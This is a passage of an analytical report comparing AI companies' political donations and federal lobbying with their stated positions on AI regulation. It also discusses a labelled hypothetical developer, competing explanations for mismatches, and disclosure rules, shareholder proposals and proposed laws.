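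"None known" does not rule out an anonymous donation. OpenAI and Anthropic aren't on the donor list that the White House released in October 2025, which Reuters' *Factbox-Trump's ballroom funded by America's biggest companies and wealthy individuals* (2025) reproduced. Nvidia isn't on it either, though it turned out to be one of the largest donors. Nvidia had asked to remain anonymous, according to Tech Oversight Project's *BOMBSHELL DOCS* (2026), and donors who made that request together gave at least $77 million.

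These gifts to the inauguration and the ballroom reveal very little about AI policy, because donors weren't choosing between supporters and opponents of AI safety laws. Anthropic and Meta disagree about state AI laws, yet both gave to the inauguration. The ballroom's donors also include the arms maker Lockheed Martin, the tobacco company Altria and the construction machinery maker Caterpillar. The federal government can help or hurt all of these donors' businesses.

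The size of a gift is also a poor guide to how friendly a company was towards Trump. Anthropic's inaugural gift was a twentieth of Google's, but Anthropic was a far smaller company in January 2025.

Nvidia's gift is the easiest to connect to a policy. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called American controls on chip exports to China a failure in May 2025, and the company loses sales whenever the government tightens them. Tech Oversight Project says Nvidia made its pledge nearly three months after reaching a deal with Trump to sell advanced chips to China. CBS News also reports that the administration granted the company export licences. The gift might have been thanks for the deal or an attempt to protect it. It can't have bought the deal, which came first, unless Nvidia had promised the money earlier. We can't tell from Nvidia's interest in selling chips whether it thinks AI developers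 should undergo safety audits.

Google told the White House in March 2025 that federal law should override state rules for the most advanced AI models. Microsoft proposed in 2023 that the government should license developers of highly capable models, though it may have changed its position since. Their PACs give to both parties, much as AnthroPAC does, and both companies gave money for a ballroom, but neither kind of giving shows whether they still hold those views. Google's spending in California could be more informative. An analyst could compare the candidates it helped with their rivals on AI regulation, which could show whether Google wants fewer state AI rules or just good relations with legislators.

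### Google DeepMind's employees

Some staff at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have made their policy views much clearer than the company has. Mission Local found that they gave at least $320,000 to federal races in 2025 and 2026. One software engineer gave $250,000 of that to the Public First super PAC. Four employees gave about $19,000 to Wiener.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who publicly resigned from DeepMind in July 2026 over its contract with the Pentagon, gave at least half of the money for Wiener. He told Mission Local that one of his reasons was the lack of federal laws requiring AI developers to report cybersecurity incidents to the government. This is unusually good evidence of motive because most donors never explain their gifts, and the policy Turner named is consistent with Wiener's record.

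The DeepMind donations lean in the same direction as those from ordinary employees at OpenAI and Meta. They aren't evidence of what Google wants, because Turner left in protest and a single engineer's gift makes up 78% of the total. They also don't show what DeepMind's staff think overall, since most of the donors' colleagues could disagree or not care.

### The verdicts

The verdicts below are based on recipients' declared positions. "Confidence" means how likely a verdict is to stay the same if more records come out or an analyst scores more of the candidates. Nvidia's verdict is about chip export controls, Microsoft's is about licensing, and those for Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz are about state AI laws.

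| Company | Clearest stated position | Largest relevant gift | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz | Against separate state AI rules | $50 million to Leading the Future | Consistent, leaving out Fairshake | High |
| Meta | Against a patchwork of state rules | $45 million to the American Technology Excellence Project, less $22 million refunded | Consistent | Medium, because the money may also have served other aims |
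| Google | For federal law overriding state rules on advanced models | Money for a California legislative super PAC | Undetermined | Low, because scoring the California candidates could change it |
| Microsoft | For licensing highly capable models, as of 2023 | None known; its $10 million for the ballroom has no clear link to licensing | Undetermined | Medium |
| Nvidia | Against strict chip export controls | None to a candidate or group with a known position; $25 million pledged to the ballroom | Undetermined | Medium |

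## Testing the result against other explanations and records

A verdict of "contradictory" describes the records but doesn't explain them. Larkfield, the invented AI developer, endorsed outside audits, and six months later its executives gave $5 million to a super PAC that opposes candidates who support such audits. Larkfield may never have meant its endorsement, but an analyst should check at least five other explanations before saying so.

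### When the words and the money disagree

| Explanation | Records to check | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The gift served another issue | Lobbying reports; candidates' positions on that issue | The super PAC attacked candidates who agreed with Larkfield on the other issue but wanted audits |
| It bought protection from a hostile government | Dates of investigations, contract disputes and gifts | The money helped nobody with power over Larkfield |
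| It was personal | The executives' earlier gifts; internal messages | Several executives gave similar amounts at the same time |
| The company changed its mind | Dated letters and testimony; amendments its lobbyists requested | Larkfield kept lobbying for the audit bill |
| The candidates were the lesser evil | Their opponents' votes and proposals | The opponents wanted much the same audit law as Larkfield |

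AI companies want many things from government besides a say in safety rules. According to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026), OpenAI sought White House support for Stargate, its plan for a huge network of data centres, while Nvidia wanted to sell advanced chips to China. Larkfield's executives may have picked their super PAC because they cared about electricity for data centres, and its candidates happened to oppose audits. This explanation is much weaker if the super PAC was set up to fight AI regulation.

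Fear of the government is a plausible motive in 2026. *The New Rules of Political Spending Oversight* (Pahlic, Freed and Sandstrom, 2026) notes that companies may feel they have to give to avoid bad regulatory decisions, and that refusing can alienate a powerful official. Officials' goodwill can also be valuable. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) reports that the White House intervened to spare the heads of Meta and Alphabet from testifying at a Senate hearing on child safety. Both companies had given money to Trump's projects, but that doesn't show the gifts caused the intervention. Fear would explain a gift to the president's own super PAC better than a gift to a group that fights supporters of audits, unless officials had made it known that they favoured that group.

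The executives may also disagree with their company. Conway and colleagues found that only 6% of the corporate stances in their data came from the chief executive personally, so a company's statement and an executive's gift often express different people's views. A personal gift still matters if the donor will later decide whether Larkfield lobbies for the audit bill.

Dates can often show whether a company changed its mind. OpenAI's president made his known gifts before the company endorsed state AI laws, so a change of mind could explain the mismatch. Larkfield's executives gave after its endorsement, so a change of mind could explain their gifts only if the company turned against audits without announcing it. If so, its lobbyists would probably have stopped supporting the audit bill or begun asking for weaker terms.

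In some races, every serious candidate opposes audits, and the donor can only choose the one who opposes them least. The relative issue score accounts for this, but not for races where the only candidate who supports audits also wants something the donor considers far worse, such as a ban on training large models. In those races, the analyst has to read the candidates' proposals. A super PAC donor can less easily claim to have chosen the lesser evil, because the donor could have spent the money in other races or kept it.

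If none of these explanations fits, insincerity becomes the most likely one. Several can also be partly true, particularly when more than one executive donated.

### When they agree

If Larkfield's executives had funded supporters of audits instead, they might have done so because they believed in audits or because they expected audits to hurt Larkfield's rivals more than Larkfield. Carney argues in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (2026) that big companies don't need to capture AI regulations because they originated them. In *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026), former diplomat James Andrew Lewis said that a company benefits from regulation "because it hinders your competitors".

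As with Anthropic, we can test this by asking which companies a rule would burden most. The most useful records would be the amendments Larkfield requested and any internal estimates of what the rule would cost it and its rivals. If Larkfield asked for an exemption that only its own products would qualify for, commercial advantage would be the better explanation. But a company may believe in audits and also be glad that it can pass them cheaply. Outsiders most need to know whether Larkfield would still support audits if they became expensive for it.

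Concern for its reputation could also explain both a company's public statements and its donation. Conway and colleagues found that companies selling to consumers took 0.24 more public stances a year than companies selling to other businesses, a gap equal to about 40% of the average. On issues other than climate, companies with more Democratic customers took more liberal stances. This suggests that companies suit their statements to their audience, although the study didn't cover AI policy.

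A company can't improve its public image with a gift the public doesn't know about. If a leak or lawsuit revealed that Larkfield had quietly funded supporters of audits, that gift would be better evidence of conviction than one it announced in a press release. An analyst should therefore look for records of what the company did when it didn't expect the public to find out.

### What lobbying reports show

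Companies that lobby the federal government file reports every quarter. The reports give the total spent, the issues and bills discussed, and the chambers and agencies contacted, but not which side the company took.

Anthropic's lobbying report for the first quarter of 2026 listed supply chain risk and "acceptable use policy", both central to its dispute with the Pentagon, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). In the second quarter its lobbyists focused on subjects including export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, and met officials at the White House, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). These reports are good evidence that the company had other interests in Washington that its political gifts might have served. They don't show whether its lobbyists sought stricter or looser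 safety standards.

*AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, from Bloomberg Government, points out that the reports also don't divide the money by issue. Meta lobbied on privacy, encryption, copyright and children's online safety as well as AI, so we can't tell how much of its total concerned AI. Some work never appears in the reports. For example, Bloomberg Government says the lobbying firm Forbes Tate helps TurbineOne, a defence AI company, with its AI messaging. Forbes Tate isn't registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so nobody has to disclose the fees.

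The first-quarter figures below come from Axios, except Nvidia's, which comes from Tech Oversight (2026). The second-quarter figures come from The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). The half-year totals for OpenAI and Anthropic come from the Financial Times, as reported in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

| Company | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 | Half-year total | Large political gifts, 2025–26 |
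|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 million | $1.2 million | $2.22 million | $50 million from its president and his wife |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $1.97 million | $3.53 million | $40 million to a nonprofit that may not use it for elections |
| Meta | $7.1 million | $5.99 million | $13.1 million | $40 million to state election groups, after refunds |
| Nvidia | $1.3 million | $1.25 million | $2.55 million | $25 million pledged to the White House ballroom, which isn't election giving |

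*Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent another $5.9 million in the third quarter. For the same quarter, *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the government watchdog POGO, gives a combined $7.5 million for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, up 22% from the second quarter. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the three companies' figures in the table add up to only $4.4 million. POGO must be counting something more, so its figure shouldn't be added to those in the table. It may be including the reports that outside lobbying firms file, which cover fees the client's own report should already include.

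The four companies together spent about $21 million on lobbying in six months. Leading the Future raised $25 million in the first quarter alone, according to Axios. In ordinary industries, lobbying budgets have been much larger than corporate PAC gifts. At OpenAI, political giving was larger than lobbying if we count its president's money. The company spent nearly $3 million on lobbying in 2025, and the Brockmans gave $50 million that year.

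Meta is an exception. It spent $26.3 million on lobbying in 2025 and $19 million in the first nine months of 2026. The total, $45.3 million, is more than the $40 million it left with its state election groups.

Lobbying is valuable evidence despite the smaller sums. The company pays for it and chooses the subjects, so it counts as the company's own spending under even the narrowest attribution rule. It also continues after the election, when legislators are deciding what a bill will say.

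### Letters, trade associations and private messages

Letters and testimony usually state a company's position and any changes it wants, which federal lobbying reports leave out. But companies write them for the public record and may ask for something else in private. For example, Issue One says Meta worked behind the scenes to add language to the Kids Online Safety Act that would have given the industry immunity from claims over child safety and privacy. Issue One campaigns against the technology industry's political influence, so draft text or emails would be better evidence than its account.

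A company can also endorse a law while its trade association lobbies against it. Among technology associations, TechNet spent $440,000 on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 and NetChoice spent $60,000, according to Issue One. The Data Center Coalition spent $420,000 in the first quarter, more than three times as much as a year earlier, according to Axios.

Membership alone is weak evidence of a company's policy preferences, because companies join associations for many reasons and a large association's position may be a compromise that some members dislike. Pahlic and colleagues count loss of control over money given to such groups among the risks of corporate political spending. Paying extra for a particular campaign or helping to choose the association's position would be stronger evidence that a company supports it. Publicly disagreeing with the association, or leaving it, would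 be good evidence that the company does not.

Private messages are often the best evidence of motive because the writers weren't trying to persuade the public, though they were usually trying to persuade somebody. When OpenAI's president told staff that he had no plans to give Leading the Future more money, he was addressing employees who had complained about the super PAC. Leakers also choose which messages to release. Lawsuits can produce a fuller set because a court can order a company to hand over everything on a subject, though careful executives may have discussed it by phone.

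### How donors may adapt

Companies that know outsiders are comparing their gifts with their statements have a reason to disclose the gifts that match and hide the ones that don't. Suppose Larkfield openly gives $50,000 to candidates who score +1 on audits and secretly gives $5 million to a nonprofit that scores −1. Under the comparison rule, the disclosed gift alone gives an agreement of +1 and a verdict of "consistent". Counting both gifts gives an agreement of (0.05 − 5) ÷ 5.05, or −0.98.

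Analysts can guard against gifts made for show by drawing no conclusion when giving falls below a set share of the donor's wealth. They can't correct for the hidden $5 million, but they can state that their conclusions cover only disclosed gifts.

Undisclosed money is already common on both sides of the AI dispute. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calculated in spring 2026 that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million from unnamed donors to its super PACs. The condition on Anthropic's gift means this money must have come from other donors. Leading the Future named all its donors, although its affiliated nonprofit doesn't have to name its own. Public First Action's network, which campaigns for transparency from AI developers, was therefore less open about its election money than its main opponent.

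Public First Action's donors may not have been hiding from scrutiny. Michael Cohen, an AI researcher who openly gave $500,000 to one of its super PACs, told Transformer that the nonprofit's arrangement "seems pretty standard". Whatever the donors intended, the arrangement makes their motives just as hard to check.

A search for a company's exact name can also miss gifts it made through a differently named entity. Transformer reports that Perplexity, an AI company and government contractor, gave Leading the Future $100,000 through a technically separate entity called Perplex AI.

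Scrutiny doesn't always lead companies to hide their political giving. Weissman (2026), in *The Corporate Spending Surge*, thinks most large companies used to avoid big disclosed gifts because they saw risks in them, such as hardening the candidates they opposed against them. That caution seems to have faded. *New Report Exposes Unprecedented Corporate Spending in 2026 Midterm Elections* (Public Citizen, 2026) puts federal corporate political spending in the midterms at a record $646 million. Some companies may want politicians to see what they gave, though a politician can know about a gift that is kept secret from the public.

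Companies could also respond by endorsing fewer specific bills, which a published count of each company's checkable positions would reveal.

### What companies could disclose

The best evidence of what companies will reveal voluntarily comes from the Center for Political Accountability's *2025 CPA-Zicklin Index of Corporate Political Disclosure and Accountability* (2025), produced with a business ethics centre at the University of Pennsylvania. It scores companies on 24 indicators, using only what they publish on their own websites. The 2025 edition covers 494 companies in the S&P 500:

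| | 2015 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 39.8% | 59.9% | 60.4% |
| Companies scoring 90% or more | 28 | 103 | 112 |
| Board oversees political spending | 214 | 319 | 328 |
| Board committee reviews direct political spending | 168 | 282 | 291 |
| Board committee reviews payments to trade associations and 501(c)(4) groups | 120 | 261 | 257 |

Disclosing gifts to nonprofits would improve the comparison rule most, because those gifts are the largest gap in the record. Companies can do this, as Anthropic did when it announced its $40 million. But Covington (2025), a law firm that advises companies on political spending, says a company may have good economic reasons to keep such gifts private. Competitors could use them to work out its strategy, and trade associations might turn away a member that had to report how the association spent its money. Publishing after a delay could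 partly address the concern about strategy, but voters would then learn of the gifts too late.

Voluntary disclosure also has a selection problem, because companies with the most embarrassing gifts have the least reason to disclose them. Palantir, a data and AI company whose co-founder Joe Lonsdale supports the Leading the Future network, scored zero on the index in both 2024 and 2025. A company may also get credit on the index for publishing a policy even if it doesn't follow that policy.

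Board approval would make it easier to attribute a gift to the company. If Larkfield's board had voted for a gift, the company could hardly say afterwards that it reflected one executive's opinion. Directors might also ask whether the gift fits what the company has said. However, most boards do much less. Society for Corporate Governance (2025), summarising the index, reports that more than 65% of S&P 500 companies require general board oversight, but only about 12% require a board committee to approve spending. "Oversight" could mean little more than reading an annual summary. Board approval also wouldn't cover executives' personal gifts, such as the Brockmans'.

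### Shareholders and the law

Shareholders of a listed company can make and vote on proposals asking it to disclose its political spending, though the votes are usually advisory. In 2025, the Center for Political Accountability's proposal won an average of 41.6% of the vote at 13 companies and a majority at five of them (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025).

Support fell in 2026 to an average of 31.7% across 12 votes, according to *2026 Proxy Season* (Carroll, Pahlic and Freed, 2026). But ten of the 29 companies that received the proposal agreed to adopt at least part of it, so a proposal can succeed without winning a vote. Carroll and colleagues, who work for the center, also note that shareholders had recently pressed roughly half or more of the companies whose index scores improved most each year. This suggests that shareholder pressure works, but doesn't prove it,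 because shareholders probably target companies that disclose little, and those companies have the most room to improve.

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Its shareholders may soon be able to use this method. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's long-standing rule, even a large investor must hold shares for a year before filing a proposal, so people who bought in the offering probably can't file one until late 2027.

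By then the method may be weaker. The commission has changed its rules so that companies can leave proposals off the ballot on their own authority, and six of the 29 did so in 2026. One agreed to adopt part of the proposal after the shareholder sued. The commission's chairman, Paul Atkins, has also pushed to end advisory proposals, according to the Center for Political Accountability.

A successful proposal would still leave gaps. The center's version covers company money, so it would apply to Anthropic's own political spending but not to its chief executive's $1 million gift. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes and can defeat any proposal he dislikes. Shareholders may also care more about profits than about consistency. If disclosure showed that a company was spending little to oppose a costly safety law, some shareholders would want it to spend more.

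A legal requirement would cover companies that don't disclose their political giving voluntarily. The DISCLOSE Act would require every group that spends on federal campaigns to name its major donors. According to the Brennan Center, it has passed the House several times but hasn't become law. The Supreme Court isn't an obvious obstacle. In *Citizens United*, the 2010 case that freed companies to spend on elections, eight of the nine justices accepted that the government may require political spenders to disclose their donors.

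The best argument against forced disclosure is that it exposes donors to retaliation. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities give state officials their major donors' names, partly because it might deter people from giving. The concern applies to AI companies too. Carroll and colleagues, who favour disclosure, warn of "an executive eager to punish perceived enemies", and a public list of donors would help such an executive identify them. A law limited to large gifts for election spending would reduce this risk, but it would probably miss gifts restricted to public education, like Anthropic's. The law would also do little good if the FEC again lacked enough commissioners to enforce it.

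A smaller change would require federal lobbying reports to state whether the client supported or opposed each bill. The three states Thieme studied already record these positions. Companies could fairly object that they often want a bill amended and neither support nor oppose it, so the form would need space for the changes they asked for. Outsiders could then compare a company's gifts with what its lobbyists asked for, even if the company had said nothing in public.
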